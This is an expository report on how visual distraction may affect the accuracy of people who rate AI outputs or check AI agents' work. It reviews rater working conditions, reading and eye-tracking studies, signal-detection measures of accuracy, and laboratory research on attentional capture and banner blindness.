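# Visual distraction and the accuracy of people who judge AI outputs

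## How people rate AI outputs and how their accuracy is measured

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce. Some read two chatbot answers and pick the better one. Others score a single answer, or check the work of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps) before it takes effect. Their judgments help train the next model and test the current one. Many of these people work at home on ordinary computers, and their screens show a lot besides the text they are judging.

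Visual distraction occurs when irrelevant things in view draw attention away from a task. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly with tasks much simpler than comparing two essays. Hardly anyone has directly tested whether it makes judgements of AI outputs less accurate, so an answer has to combine measurements of people who make these judgements with predictions based on experiments on other tasks. In this report, a *rater* compares, scores or labels AI outputs, usually to train or evaluate a model. An *overseer* checks an AI system's work or actions and can correct or stop them.

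### The task and the screen around it

In the most common rating task, a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better response, perhaps also ticking a reason. Outlier, a company that supplies training data, lists "Choose the right response" first among the common tasks on its recruiting page, *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*. Each choice produces a *preference label*, a record of which response the rater judged better. Developers use large numbers of these labels to train models towards what people prefer. One Outlier worker in India described the job more broadly, telling AlgorithmWatch for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* that it was to analyse, validate and compare two answers.

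A rater scoring a single response has no second one to compare it with and must rely on a remembered standard. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) gave crowd workers both tasks, scoring single responses and comparing two. With only one response on the screen, people finished early and had time to reread it.

Approving an agent's work differs even more from comparing two responses. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants asked an AI tool for help with a writing task, received a plan and a draft that followed it, and then gave feedback on both. The error may be in a single step of the plan. A rater who overlooks something when comparing two responses may still pick the right one, but an overseer who overlooks an error approves work that contains it.

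A timer usually appears alongside the text. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that 69% had to meet an average estimated time per task. More than half of those workers thought the time was often too short for accurate work, and some respondents described tasks that expire unpaid when time runs out. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints a newspaper report about a rater of Google's Gemini models whose timer was cut from 30 minutes to 15, for responses of about 500 words that also needed fact-checking.

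Two thirds of the workers in the union survey also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, mostly without pay. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021) lists finding good tasks, messaging the people who post them and managing payments as unpaid parts of the job, and each of these probably means another tab. Almost Social (2026) quotes a magazine report on AI trainers who asked one another in the chat program Slack how long the evening's tasks would last, and whether they could sleep. In Longreads, a screenwriter describes typing scoring rubrics into an online table while queueing on a 24-hour video call to speak to a reviewer. Contractors for Mercor, another supplier of training data, must install time-tracking software, according to Futurism. Distractions can also come from off the screen, as for one evaluator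 in the union survey who works while a small daughter plays and naps.

The survey reached people through unions, worker networks and social media, so it probably over-represents dissatisfied people. It shows what raters have within reach, but measuring how often they turn to it would require activity records.

A screen like this can distract a rater in several ways, which laboratory research treats separately. A red badge that pops up in a corner may draw the rater's eyes from the text involuntarily. Psychologists call this *attentional capture*, and the colour, brightness, motion or sudden appearance that makes the badge stand out is its *salience*. A rater who keeps reading while following a Slack thread is doing two tasks at once, and the resulting loss of speed or accuracy is *dual-task interference*. An *interruption* makes the rater leave the item, for example to claim a new task or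 answer a child, and resume it later. A single notification can cause all three within a minute if the rater glances at it, reads on while wondering what the message is about, and then opens it.

### How raters read

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes PreferRead, the most detailed record of raters at work. The dataset covers 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses from an existing preference dataset. Three people judged each pair, and each of the 300 participants judged ten pairs. The prompt and responses together averaged 356 words. All the text was blurred, and participants had to move the mouse over words to reveal them, so the software could log which words each person uncovered and for how long.

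In 54% of trials, people went back to a section they had already left. They returned most often to the response they ended up choosing (38.4% of cases, against 25.4% for the one they rejected), and when they re-read anything, they usually looked at the chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting, which would mean that raters check the response they chose more often than the one they rejected.

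People also uncovered only about 55% of the words in the responses for long enough to count as reading. Readers normally pass over words like "a" and "the", but the gaps clustered towards the ends of responses. They were also larger in rejected responses (about 22 words skipped) than in chosen ones (about 16). Many raters seem to make up their minds partway through the text.

Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often. Those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. The share of words covered did not differ between the two groups. These results don't show that re-reading improves labels, because the difficulty of the pair could explain both the reading and the disagreement. Raters may look back once to confirm an obvious winner, but go back and forth over a close pair and split their votes.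 De Langis and colleagues found that raters did not re-read similar responses more, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, since two responses can differ in wording and still be equally good.

The blur slows people down, as several participants in a pilot complained, and hides the surrounding text that readers normally see in their peripheral vision. A few participants thought the small window helped them concentrate. People may be more or less easily distracted when reading through the window than when reading an ordinary page, and the data can't show which.

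Eye tracking avoids the blur. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded 24 people in a laboratory as they read and rated two responses in turn and then chose between them. Their eyes never settled on about half of the words, which is close to what the mouse data suggest. They spent slightly longer per word on responses labelled as rejected in the original dataset, regardless of which ones they rejected themselves. Chang and colleagues used webcams to track the eyes of crowd workers outside the laboratory. The workers focused mostly on the early part of a response, some barely read at all, and in side-by-side comparisons they moved faster through the left-hand response than the right. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach to pairs of images.

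These datasets were filtered in ways that make sense for studying reading but remove much of the evidence that raters were distracted. De Langis and colleagues deleted every pause of more than four seconds on a word, partly because the person might have been distracted. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues discarded glances that landed well outside the text, at the edges and corners of the screen. Chang and colleagues screened workers partly by how much of their gaze fell inside the response boxes.

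### Measuring accuracy

Showing that distraction makes raters less accurate requires a right answer to score them against. Companies often use *gold items*, which have a known correct answer and are mixed unannounced into the ordinary work. A worker in the union survey described weekly quality-control tasks that seem to serve this purpose. Researchers can also plant errors. The 2026 experiment on execution plans gave all participants the same AI-written plans with deliberate mistakes, so that the experimenters could count both the mistakes people missed and the sound steps they distrusted. Items with an indisputable answer tend to be easier than the rest of the queue, so a rater can pass every gold item while distraction makes their closer judgments less accurate.

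When nobody knows the right answer, researchers usually measure agreement between raters instead of accuracy. A standard measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. In PreferRead, alpha was 0.25, and participants' choices matched the original dataset's label 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices.

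Raters can agree without being accurate, however. If all three raters skip the last paragraph of a response and the error is there, they will agree and all be wrong. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants had to say which of two texts a machine had written, so their answers could be checked. Those who got no feedback were right 55.4% of the time. Several of them were consistently wrong, probably because they had settled on a bad rule, and two such people would agree almost perfectly. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, since two careful raters can differ on a matter of taste without either making a mistake. A distraction that pushed every rater towards the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, could raise agreement while lowering accuracy.

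The share of correct answers has a weakness of its own, because it mixes up how well a person can see flaws with how willing that person is to reject things. Signal detection theory separates the two. Treat a flaw as the signal. A *hit* is a flawed output that the rater rejects, and a *false alarm* is a sound output that the rater rejects. Write H for the proportion of flawed outputs rejected, F for the proportion of sound outputs rejected, and z(p) for the point on a standard normal curve that has a proportion p of the area below it. Then

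d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

*Sensitivity* is how well a rater tells flawed outputs from sound ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence of a flaw the rater needs before rejecting an output. It is zero for a rater with no leaning and positive for one who leans towards accepting. The formulas for both assume that the strength of the rater's impression of a flaw is normally distributed among flawed outputs and among sound ones, with the same spread in each group.

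Suppose a rater working in quiet rejects 80% of flawed outputs (hits) and 20% of sound ones (false alarms). Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. With notifications switched on, the hit rate falls to 0.65 while the false alarm rate stays at 0.20. Since z(0.65) is 0.39, d′ drops to 1.23 and c rises to 0.23, so the rater has become worse at telling flawed outputs from sound ones and also leans towards accepting. If the false alarm rate had instead fallen to 0.10, d′ would be 1.67, almost unchanged, and the rater would have missed more flaws only because of leniency. The hit rate is 0.65 in both cases, so telling them apart requires the false alarm rate as well.

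Overall accuracy may hardly change even when raters catch far fewer flaws. If 5 in 100 outputs are flawed and the hit rate, the share of flawed outputs that raters catch, falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the share of correct verdicts falls only from 80% to 79.25%, assuming raters still judge 80% of the flawless outputs correctly.

In real data, d′ and c usually change together. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a conference talk about proctors who check AI alerts, some of them fabricated, against video footage. Under new instructions to look for independent evidence before upholding an alert, proctors rejected 71% of fabricated alerts, up from 50%, and 13% of genuine ones, up from 9%. By the formulas above, d′ rose from 1.34 to 1.68 and c fell from 0.67 to 0.29, so the proctors became both better at telling fabricated alerts from genuine ones and more willing to reject alerts. The figures come from successive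 studies rather than randomised groups, so the changes may have other causes.

A rater comparing two responses cannot reject both, so bias appears as a preference for one side of the screen. De Langis and colleagues looked for such a preference and found none.

### The state of direct evidence

As of December 2026, searches of the main preprint server for computer science and of the open web found no randomised experiment that added irrelevant visual distractors to a screen for rating AI outputs and measured the raters' accuracy. These searches could have missed a study listed only in medical or psychological databases. There are experiments on related questions.

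Several sources show that task design affects the labels people give. Eckman (2026), in *AAPOR short course 2026*, reports that five versions of one annotation task yielded "offensive" labels at rates from 52% to 59%. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, argue that an awkward interface can hinder even a simple choice between two summaries. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, showed AI-suggested labels to 350 annotators as text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted among the answer options. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster. The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), measured the accuracy of 2,784 participants who checked AI suggestions about companies' greenhouse gas emissions. It varied the quality of the first few suggestions,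 the effort needed to make a correction, and the pay, but not distraction.

*The Performance--Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of visual distraction, because it changed what catches the eye on a rating screen and measured accuracy. Twelve annotators read chatbot answers under four display methods, including plain text and text with coloured highlights on sentences that a detection program suspected of being made up. Each annotator saw 20 answers per method and took a three-question quiz on each, which gave 960 trials to score, 105 of which ran out of time. But a highlight on a doubtful sentence directs the reader to something that may matter for the judgement, unlike a flashing message about tomorrow's tasks. Twelve people are also too few to settle much about raters in general.

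## When a salient object captures attention

Many laboratory experiments on attentional capture use the additional singleton task, which grew out of a question about road signs. The Dutch psychologist Jan Theeuwes was studying traffic behaviour when an engineer asked which of two very conspicuous signs drivers would look at first. In *35+ years of the additional singleton task*, Theeuwes (2026) recalls that he found no clear answer in the literature, so he designed an experiment to find out.

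### The additional singleton task

A *singleton* is the one item in a display that differs from the rest in some feature, such as the only red shape among green ones. In the best-known version of the task, participants see a ring of five to nine green shapes, one a diamond and the rest circles, each containing a short line. They have to find the diamond and press one key if its line is horizontal and another if it is vertical. On some trials, one of the circles is red. The red circle is never the target, so participants have no reason to look at it. The difference in response time between trials with and without the red circle shows how much it slows them down.

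Having people report the line separates finding the diamond from choosing which key to press. In one experiment, Theeuwes and colleagues told people before each trial whether to expect an odd shape or an odd colour. When people only had to report whether an odd item was present, a correct hint made them faster, which looked like better search. When they had to report the line instead, the advantage disappeared, so the hint had apparently helped them respond rather than search.

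Theeuwes published two versions of the task, in 1991 and 1992, and the distractor slowed people much more in the first. In the 1991 version, the features kept swapping. The target could be a diamond among circles or a circle among diamonds, and the distractor could be green among red items or red among green. The distractor slowed people by about 130 milliseconds. In the 1992 version, the target was always a green diamond and the distractor always a red circle, and the slowdown was only 20 to 30 milliseconds. Researchers later traced most of the difference to the previous trial. After someone finds a red target, red items attract attention more strongly on the next trial, even if red now marks the distractor. The smaller slowdown persisted after as many as 2,000 trials.

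The slowdown also depends on how strongly the distractor stands out compared with the target. People needed about 500 milliseconds to find a red item among green ones, but about 560 to find a diamond among circles, so the colour was more salient than the shape. When Theeuwes used a distractor closer in colour to the green shapes, and less salient than the diamond, it no longer slowed people down. But in an eye-tracking experiment reported in *Salience-Based Selection*, a distractor slightly less salient than the target (it took about 24 milliseconds longer to detect) still drew 22.5% of first eye movements.

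The distractor's distance from the target also matters. With nine shapes on the screen, the distractor slowed responses by about 70 milliseconds when it was next to the target and by about 15 when it was on the opposite side. *Measuring the dynamics of attentional capture in hand and eye movements* (Gurr, Moher and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that found no sign of capture when the distractor and target were on opposite sides. One explanation is that suppressing a distractor also suppresses whatever is close to it.

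Most of these results concern speed, while the question about raters concerns accuracy. Gurr and colleagues note that distractors generally raise error rates too. Theeuwes and Chen measured sensitivity (d′) by showing the shapes briefly and then covering them. An odd-coloured item appeared either 60 or 500 milliseconds before the shapes. Sensitivity at its location was above normal after the shorter delay and below normal after the longer one, as if attention had gone there and then avoided returning. So capture can change what people perceive, at least when the display vanishes before they can take a second look.

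A salient object impairs some people's performance more than others', but the task measures these differences poorly. In an online study, people's impairment in one session correlated at only 0.42 with their impairment two months later. A company could not use the task to identify distractible raters with much confidence.

### Rare distractors and practice

The longest delays come from distractors that people see only once. Adam, Yang and Serences (2024), in *First encounters*, point out that laboratory participants usually see dozens or hundreds of distractors, so they may take on resisting distraction as a second task. In everyday life, people often see a distractor only once. Theeuwes reports that a single surprise distractor in this line of research slowed responses by about 370 to 580 milliseconds, or about nine to fifteen times the usual amount.

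The same pattern appears with smaller differences in frequency. Müller and colleagues varied the share of trials with a distractor from 20% to 100% and found that capture was strongest when distractors were relatively rare. *Unpredictable singleton distractors in visual search can be subject to second-order suppression* (Drisdelle, Zivony and Eimer, 2025) describes an experiment in which an odd-coloured item appeared on either 20% or 80% of trials. The frequent distractors interfered less even when their colour changed unpredictably, so people had evidently learned something more general than to ignore a particular colour.

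A distractor slows people down because attention has to move to the object and then leave it again. Theeuwes thinks practice mainly shortens the second step, which would explain why frequency matters so much. Someone who has seen the red circle a hundred times recognises it at once as irrelevant and moves on, whereas someone who has never seen it may stop to work out what it is. On this view, a frequent distractor still captures attention, but only briefly.

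Other researchers think people learn to prevent capture altogether. Vatterott and Vecera gave the distractor a new colour in each block of trials, and it captured attention only in the first half of a block. Savelson, Hauck and colleagues (2024) revisited this result and concluded, in the title of their conference abstract, that such learning "occurs rapidly but is difficult" to measure. *From Capture to Control* (2026) reports that initial capture increases later suppression, so being distracted once may help people learn to ignore something.

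Response times alone can't settle this disagreement, because a very brief shift of attention to the distractor would produce nearly the same response time as no shift at all. The disagreement may not matter much for predicting delays, since both views imply that a familiar badge delays people less than a new one. But people in a surprise trial may also pause to wonder whether the experiment has changed, so half a second is a poor estimate of the delay that every unexpected object causes.

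### Three accounts of capture

Theeuwes attributes the cost to *stimulus-driven capture*. The visual system first processes all the items at once, and attention goes to the most salient one, the red circle, whatever the person intends. Once the person recognises that the circle is not the target, attention moves to the diamond. The person's goals affect how quickly attention leaves the circle.

A slower response could mean that attention went to the red circle first, or that it went straight to the diamond but took longer to get there because another odd item was competing with it. Psychologists call the second kind of delay a *filtering cost*. To tell the two apart, experimenters put letters inside the shapes. People responded more slowly when the letter in the distractor conflicted with the one in the target than when the two matched. Theeuwes concludes that attention had gone to the distractor,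 because its letter should have had no effect unless people had processed it. Folk and colleagues interpret such effects differently.

Folk, Remington and Johnston (1992) proposed the main rival account, *contingent capture*, in which an irrelevant object captures attention only if it matches what the person is looking for. In a typical experiment, people search for a red letter among letters of other colours. Just before the letters appear, a coloured cue flashes at one of their locations, chosen at random. If the cue captures attention, people should respond faster when the target appears in the same place. The standard result is that cues in the target's colour have this effect, while equally conspicuous cues in another colour usually don't (Gaspelin, Egeth and Luck, 2023, *A Critique of the Attentional Window Account of Capture Failures*).

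Theeuwes replies that the other cues do capture attention, but that attention has already left them by the time the letters appear. Gaspelin and colleagues reject this explanation, citing earlier work against it.

In *A new technique for estimating the probability of attentional capture*, Rigsby, Stilwell and colleagues (2023) estimated that even matching cues captured attention on only about 30% of trials. An average delay of 20 milliseconds could therefore mean a tiny delay every time or a much longer one now and then, and the difference would matter for a rater who glances at a passage only once.

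The third account, *signal suppression*, combines parts of the other two. Sawaki and Luck, and later Gaspelin and Luck, argued that every salient object produces an "attend-to-me" signal, as Theeuwes would expect, but that people can suppress the signal before attention moves. Much of the evidence comes from a modified task in which the diamond appears among mixed shapes, such as squares and hexagons, so people have to look for a diamond rather than any odd shape.

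In one such experiment, more than 45% of first eye movements went to the target and 12% to any given ordinary distractor. Only 5% went to the odd-coloured distractor when it was present, even though it was the most conspicuous. In other experiments, a letter flashes inside every shape on some trials, and people try to report as many letters as they can. They report fewer from the odd-coloured shape than from the ordinary distractors.

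Stilwell and Anderson (2025), in *Signal suppression makes search less effortful*, compared distractors that contrasted strongly with the other shapes, such as red among blue, with weaker ones, such as teal among blue. People suppressed the stronger distractors more, and were willing to squeeze a hand grip harder to get blocks of trials with them. When people searched for an odd shape among identical ones, both distractors captured attention equally and this preference disappeared. Salience alone can't explain these results, because the effect of the same colours depended on how people were searching.

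But the results don't prove suppression either. People looking for a green diamond may give extra weight to everything green. The green distractors would then attract more looks, and the red one fewer by comparison, without being suppressed. McDonald, Tay and Carson (2025) raise this possibility in *Re-examining electrophysiological evidence for proactive suppression of salient visual distractors*. In its favour, they cite experiments by Oxner and colleagues in which the difference in letter reports was absent when the ordinary distractors did not share the target's colour. People can probably avoid looking at a salient object in some conditions, but how they do it is much less certain.

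Expectation may also contribute to the original effect. *Top-Down Prioritization of Salient Items May Produce the So-Called Stimulus-Driven Capture* argues that people always tend to look for unique items, so some capture that looks automatic reflects a priority they brought to the task. On this view, a surprise distractor would still attract attention because it is unique.

### Searching all at once or item by item

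Much of the dispute concerns how people search. People can process a whole display in parallel when the target is easy to spot, such as one diamond among many circles, but they have to examine items one at a time or in small groups when it is hard to spot. Researchers often infer which kind of search people are using from the *search slope*, the extra time each additional item takes. A slope near zero suggests parallel search and a steep one suggests serial search, although people who search quickly in groups can also produce a nearly flat slope.

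Theeuwes (2023), in *The Attentional Capture Debate*, argues that salient distractors capture attention in parallel search and can be ignored in serial search. An experiment published by Jonides and Yantis in 1988 illustrates serial search. People looked for a particular letter among three, five or seven letters, one red and the rest green. The red letter was the target no more often than any other. Each extra letter slowed people just as much when the target was red as when it was green. If the red letter had captured attention, they would have found a red target quickly however many letters there were.

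Theeuwes later varied the number of shapes on the screen while people searched for a specific one. With few shapes, each additional one added about 12 milliseconds to the search, and the coloured distractor had little or no effect. In displays of 12 or 20, the shapes were closer together and the target stood out more from its neighbours. Additional shapes now added almost no search time, but the distractor slowed people by about 65 to 80 milliseconds.

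More recently, de Waard and Theeuwes tested for parallel search without relying on slopes. They put two targets in each display that called for either the same response or different ones. If people process both targets at once, conflicting responses should slow them down. Conflicting responses did slow people down in the classic task, and the coloured distractor captured attention. In a display that required at least partly serial search, the conflict had little or no effect and the distractor did not impair performance.

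Theeuwes explains the pattern by an *attentional window*, the area a person processes at any moment. People narrow this window to find an inconspicuous target, and a salient object outside it has no effect. A wide window makes an easy search faster but lets any conspicuous object capture attention.

Gaspelin and colleagues object that the window would have to be implausibly narrow. In their eye-tracking experiment, people's first eye movements went to the target far more often than chance. The visual system must therefore have processed the shapes before the eyes moved, and they argue that it should also have registered that one item was a different colour. Theeuwes (2023), in *The Attentional Window, Search Difficulty and Search Modes*, answers that features can guide a serial search, so that people search only the red items, for instance, and that the window can change size during a single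 search. This flexibility makes the account harder to test, because a window that can change size within a trial fits many results after the fact.

They also point to easy searches in which salient objects didn't capture attention. In one experiment with cues, each additional item added only 6 milliseconds to the search, which suggests a broad window, yet cues that didn't match the target had no effect. Leber and Egeth trained one group to look for any odd shape and another to look for a specific shape. Both groups then did the same easy search, in which each additional item added less than 2 milliseconds. The distractor slowed the first group by 20 milliseconds and the second by only 6, and the 6-millisecond slowdown could easily be due to chance.

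Theeuwes replies that the second group had at least 480 practice trials, enough to make serial search very fast. That is possible, but then a flat slope can no longer count as evidence of parallel search. Theeuwes again explains the cue results by saying that attention was captured and then withdrawn, citing recordings by Klink and colleagues from macaques performing a version of the task. The monkeys' eyes went straight to the target, but neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex, at first responded more strongly at the distractor's location. The response fell below normal about 150 milliseconds later. This happened even though one monkey had completed more than 34,000 trials and the other almost 14,000.

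The recordings show that an early response to a distractor can occur without appearing in eye movements. It is less clear whether that response amounts to capture. Gaspelin and Luck would also expect roughly the same pattern, a strong signal followed by suppression, if the early activity only marks the object as salient before attention has moved.

Another disagreement concerns an experiment by Wang and Theeuwes, who found suppression with four shapes but some capture with ten. Theeuwes attributes the change to a shift from serial to parallel search. Gaspelin and colleagues note that the search slopes in this experiment were steep, at 18.5 to 26.2 milliseconds per item, and if anything steeper than in the earlier work that found suppression. Stilwell and Gaspelin then used the same displays but corrected the letter test, which had been so hard that scores couldn't fall much further. They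 found suppression with ten shapes too. In his reply, Theeuwes doesn't address the flaw in the letter test.

By 2026 the attentional window looked doubtful. Theeuwes acknowledges two new studies, one by Ma, Luck and Gaspelin and the other by Ruthruff and colleagues, that varied the window's size directly. Neither found that capture depended on whether the distractor was inside it. Coloured distractors still usually have less effect in difficult searches, but there is now no agreed explanation for this.

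Objects that appear suddenly are an important exception. Yantis and Jonides found in the 1980s that these *abrupt onsets* capture attention even in serial search, under conditions where a static odd colour does not. *Overt Attentional Suppression of Highly Salient Onsets*, a conference abstract, compares the two. People took longer to detect abrupt onsets than odd-coloured items, so by that measure the onsets were less salient. Yet the onsets slowed search and drew people's eyes, while people suppressed the coloured items. A message that pops up may therefore be harder to ignore than a brighter banner that was already there, although newness is easy to confuse with salience.

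### Electrical recordings from the brain

Electrodes on the scalp can show how the brain responds to a distractor before the person presses a key. When someone attends to an object on the left or right of a display, the signal at the back of the head on the opposite side usually becomes more negative after about 200 milliseconds. Researchers call this change the N2pc and use it as a sign that attention has selected the object. A positive signal on the side of the head opposite the distractor, called the distractor positivity or P<sub>D</sub>, is supposed to show that the brain is suppressing the distractor.

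Sawaki and Luck had people look for a particular letter, such as a small green T, in a display that sometimes contained one letter in another colour. The odd-coloured letter produced no N2pc, but it produced a positive signal starting about 100 to 120 milliseconds after the display appeared. Sawaki and Luck took this as evidence that people suppressed the letter before attention could move to it. The finding became important evidence for the signal suppression hypothesis.

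McDonald and colleagues tested whether the early positive signal reflects suppression. If it does, it should disappear when people are looking for the odd-coloured letter. They first repeated the original task with 27 students and found the same signal. Then they showed the same kinds of displays to 27 other students, who had to press a button whenever they saw a letter in a different colour.

The positive signal was still there, but it was measurable only for targets in the upper half of the display, where the N2pc is smaller and later and so less likely to hide it. It averaged 0.31 microvolts there, compared with 0.38 for the odd-coloured letter in the first experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were clearly not suppressing a letter that they detected 97.7% of the time. McDonald and colleagues conclude that the early signal reflects the letter's salience.

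Sawaki and Luck had already tried to rule out something like this. In a control experiment, they gave people a demanding task at the centre of the screen, and the odd-coloured letter further out no longer produced the positive signal. They reasoned that an automatic response to colour would have remained. McDonald and colleagues answer that concentrating on the centre may have prevented the salience signal from arising, leaving nothing to suppress. Sawaki and Luck had themselves suggested this could happen.

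In the repeated experiment, the signal lasted until about 235 milliseconds after the display appeared, so its later part could still reflect some suppression after the early response. McDonald and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that when Sawaki and Luck swapped the colours unpredictably, the signal ended by 200 milliseconds and people still did not attend to the distractor. Suppression may sometimes help people ignore salient objects, but on this evidence it isn't always necessary.

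The findings are also a problem for Theeuwes's account, because the odd-coloured letter never produced an N2pc when it was irrelevant. Theeuwes could answer that finding a small T among similar letters is hard and forces people to search serially, and that the window account predicts no capture in a serial search. People found only 60% of the letter targets, which suggests the search was indeed hard. McDonald and colleagues think the results better fit contingent capture and related theories in which people give extra weight to the features they need. An experiment that reversed the task in an easy parallel search would be a fairer test of stimulus-driven capture.

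### Objects once paired with reward

An object can also attract attention because it was associated with reward in the past. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis described this effect, *value-driven capture*, in 2011. *Terms of debate* (Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. People repeatedly search for red and green targets, and the red ones earn a higher reward. Later they search for a shape, and colour is irrelevant to the task. A red distractor now interferes more than a green one, although neither colour earns a reward any longer.

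This differs from ordinary salience, because red and green can be equally conspicuous, and from contingent capture, because people are no longer looking for red. Liesefeld and colleagues classify it as *selection history*, the lasting effects of what people have attended to before, along with priming from the previous trial and learning where distractors tend to appear. They note that objects associated with unpleasant outcomes can gain priority in the same way.

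In 2012 Theeuwes and Belopolsky reported that rewarding stimuli can capture the eyes as well as attention, which supports the 2011 paper's finding with a different measure. Their study was related to the original experiment but did not repeat it exactly, and Liesefeld and colleagues do not say how large or reliable the original effect is. For a rater paid by the task, the colour or icon that signals available work might come to capture attention in the same way, but that is an inference from laboratory experiments with coloured shapes.

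### What all sides accept

*Terms of debate* is useful because its 21 authors include Theeuwes, Gaspelin and Egeth, as well as others who disagree with all three. They define *distraction* as the processing of irrelevant information that impairs search, which includes both attentional capture and filtering costs. A slower response therefore shows distraction, but researchers need evidence of where attention went to show capture.

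The group also distinguishes being a singleton from being salient. An item is either the only one of its kind or not, but salience comes in degrees and depends on the surroundings. For example, an item in a slightly different shade of green can be a singleton that hardly anyone notices. There is also no agreed way to measure salience. Computer models often perform poorly on laboratory displays, and it isn't clear that different behavioural tests produce the same results. That makes it hard to resolve arguments about whether a distractor was salient enough to capture attention.

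Researchers with different theories all describe attention as the outcome of a competition. Salience, current goals and past experience all affect which object wins, and no object captures attention in every situation. In the 2023 exchange, Theeuwes found that the commentators agreed on the basic case, in which a more salient distractor captures attention when the target itself pops out and people search in parallel. Everyone also accepts that people sometimes manage to ignore conspicuous things. They disagree about when people can do so, and whether attention briefly shifts to the object first.

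The paper acknowledges that its displays are artificial. It gives the example of fetching keys from a friend's home, where it isn't obvious what counts as the display or which of the many things in view counts as an item. A page of text raises the same difficulty. Someone reading an AI's answer takes in a few words at a time, which is more like serial search than a glance at a ring of circles, but the reader is trying to understand sentences rather than find a diamond. How much a banner beside the text disrupts reading depends partly on *perceptual load*, the share of a person's perceptual capacity that the reading takes up.

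## Distracting objects beside text that is being read

A person reading a chatbot's answer can make out only a few words at a time. Sharp vision covers about 2 degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, so the eyes must jump along each line. Psychologists call the jumps *saccades* and the pauses between them *fixations*. Higgins, Leinenger and Rayner (2014), in *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, give typical figures for reading. A saccade covers seven to nine letters, and readers take in almost nothing during it. A fixation lasts about a quarter of a second. Readers fixate about 70% of the words, and 10 to 15% of their saccades go backwards.

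Readers of English get useful information about letters up to three or four characters to the left of each fixation and 14 or 15 to the right, but none from the lines above and below. Attention moves to the next word slightly before the eyes do, which saves 30 to 50 milliseconds once the eyes arrive.

People reading a text usually can't read a banner in the margin without looking away from the text, but they can notice it move or suddenly appear because that doesn't take sharp vision. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, contains a map of the visual field, and the most active places on the map are candidates for the next saccade (a rapid eye movement). A flashing icon can therefore compete with the next word as the target of that saccade, although frontal areas of the brain may help hold back an unwanted one.

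People can also miss a change if it happens during a saccade. In one experiment that Higgins and colleagues describe, about a third of a flock of birds vanished from a picture while viewers' eyes were moving, and viewers noticed something odd only about 10% of the time. But saccades take up a small part of reading time, so this offers little protection against a banner that keeps moving.

Studies of web advertisements have measured several effects called distraction: glances at the advertisement, slower reading, annoyance, and poorer understanding of the text. Any of these can happen without the others. A rater may lose half a second glancing at a banner and still choose the right response, or may miss an error in the text without ever looking at the banner.

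### Load theory

The psychologist Nilli Lavie developed load theory in the 1990s to explain why people process irrelevant objects only some of the time. According to the theory, perception has a limited capacity, and any capacity the task doesn't use goes automatically to other things in view. Distractors therefore go largely unprocessed when the display is demanding enough to use up that capacity, but people can't help processing them when the display is easy.

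In 1997, Rees, Frith and Lavie tested whether people register movement around words less when their task is harder, using a task fairly close to reading. People looked at words in the centre of a screen while dots moved around the words. The easy task was to check whether each word was in capital letters, and the hard task was to check whether it had two syllables. During the hard task, a brain area that responds to motion was less active, and people experienced a weaker illusion of movement afterwards. People apparently registered the movement less when they had to judge a word's sound.

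Holding more in memory makes people easier to distract. In a 2004 experiment by Lavie and colleagues, people memorised either one digit or six, then searched for a target letter while ignoring another letter off to the side. When the irrelevant letter matched the wrong response, it slowed people more if they were remembering six digits. Lavie argues that people need working memory to keep track of what matters, so they are worse at ignoring distractors when it is full.

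Yehoshua Tsal, who wrote the first paper on the theory with Lavie, later became one of its critics. He and Hanna Benoni object that nobody has defined perceptual load precisely. Without an independent measure, researchers may call a task high-load because distractors had no effect, and then use the high load to explain why they had no effect.

They also argue that the high-load displays in many of the letter experiments contained more letters, which could dilute the distractor's influence. When they added letters but kept the target easy to pick out, the distractor still lost its effect. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with moving dots, because the display was the same in both versions. But people may have narrowed their attention to the word in the harder version, which would explain the result even if they hadn't run out of capacity.

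Some distractors, such as familiar faces, draw attention even when load is high. The theory also has little support from research on web pages. In one experiment, people shopped online with either few or many items on the page, and then a banner appeared. Those with fewer items reported the banner slightly more often, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Judging a long response may load both perception and memory. A reader of a dense passage has little perceptual capacity to spare for a banner. A rater also has to remember the prompt, the scoring rules and the first response, which would make the same banner harder to ignore. The theory has no way to weigh these effects against each other, so it can't predict whether raters are more or less distractible than people reading the news. The balance probably also shifts within a single item, for instance when the rater moves from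 an easy introduction to a table of figures.

### Banner blindness

In 1998, Benway and Lane watched people search a company's internal website for a link to courses about the internet. People often missed large, colourful banners, even ones that could have helped them. Benway and Lane called this *banner blindness*.

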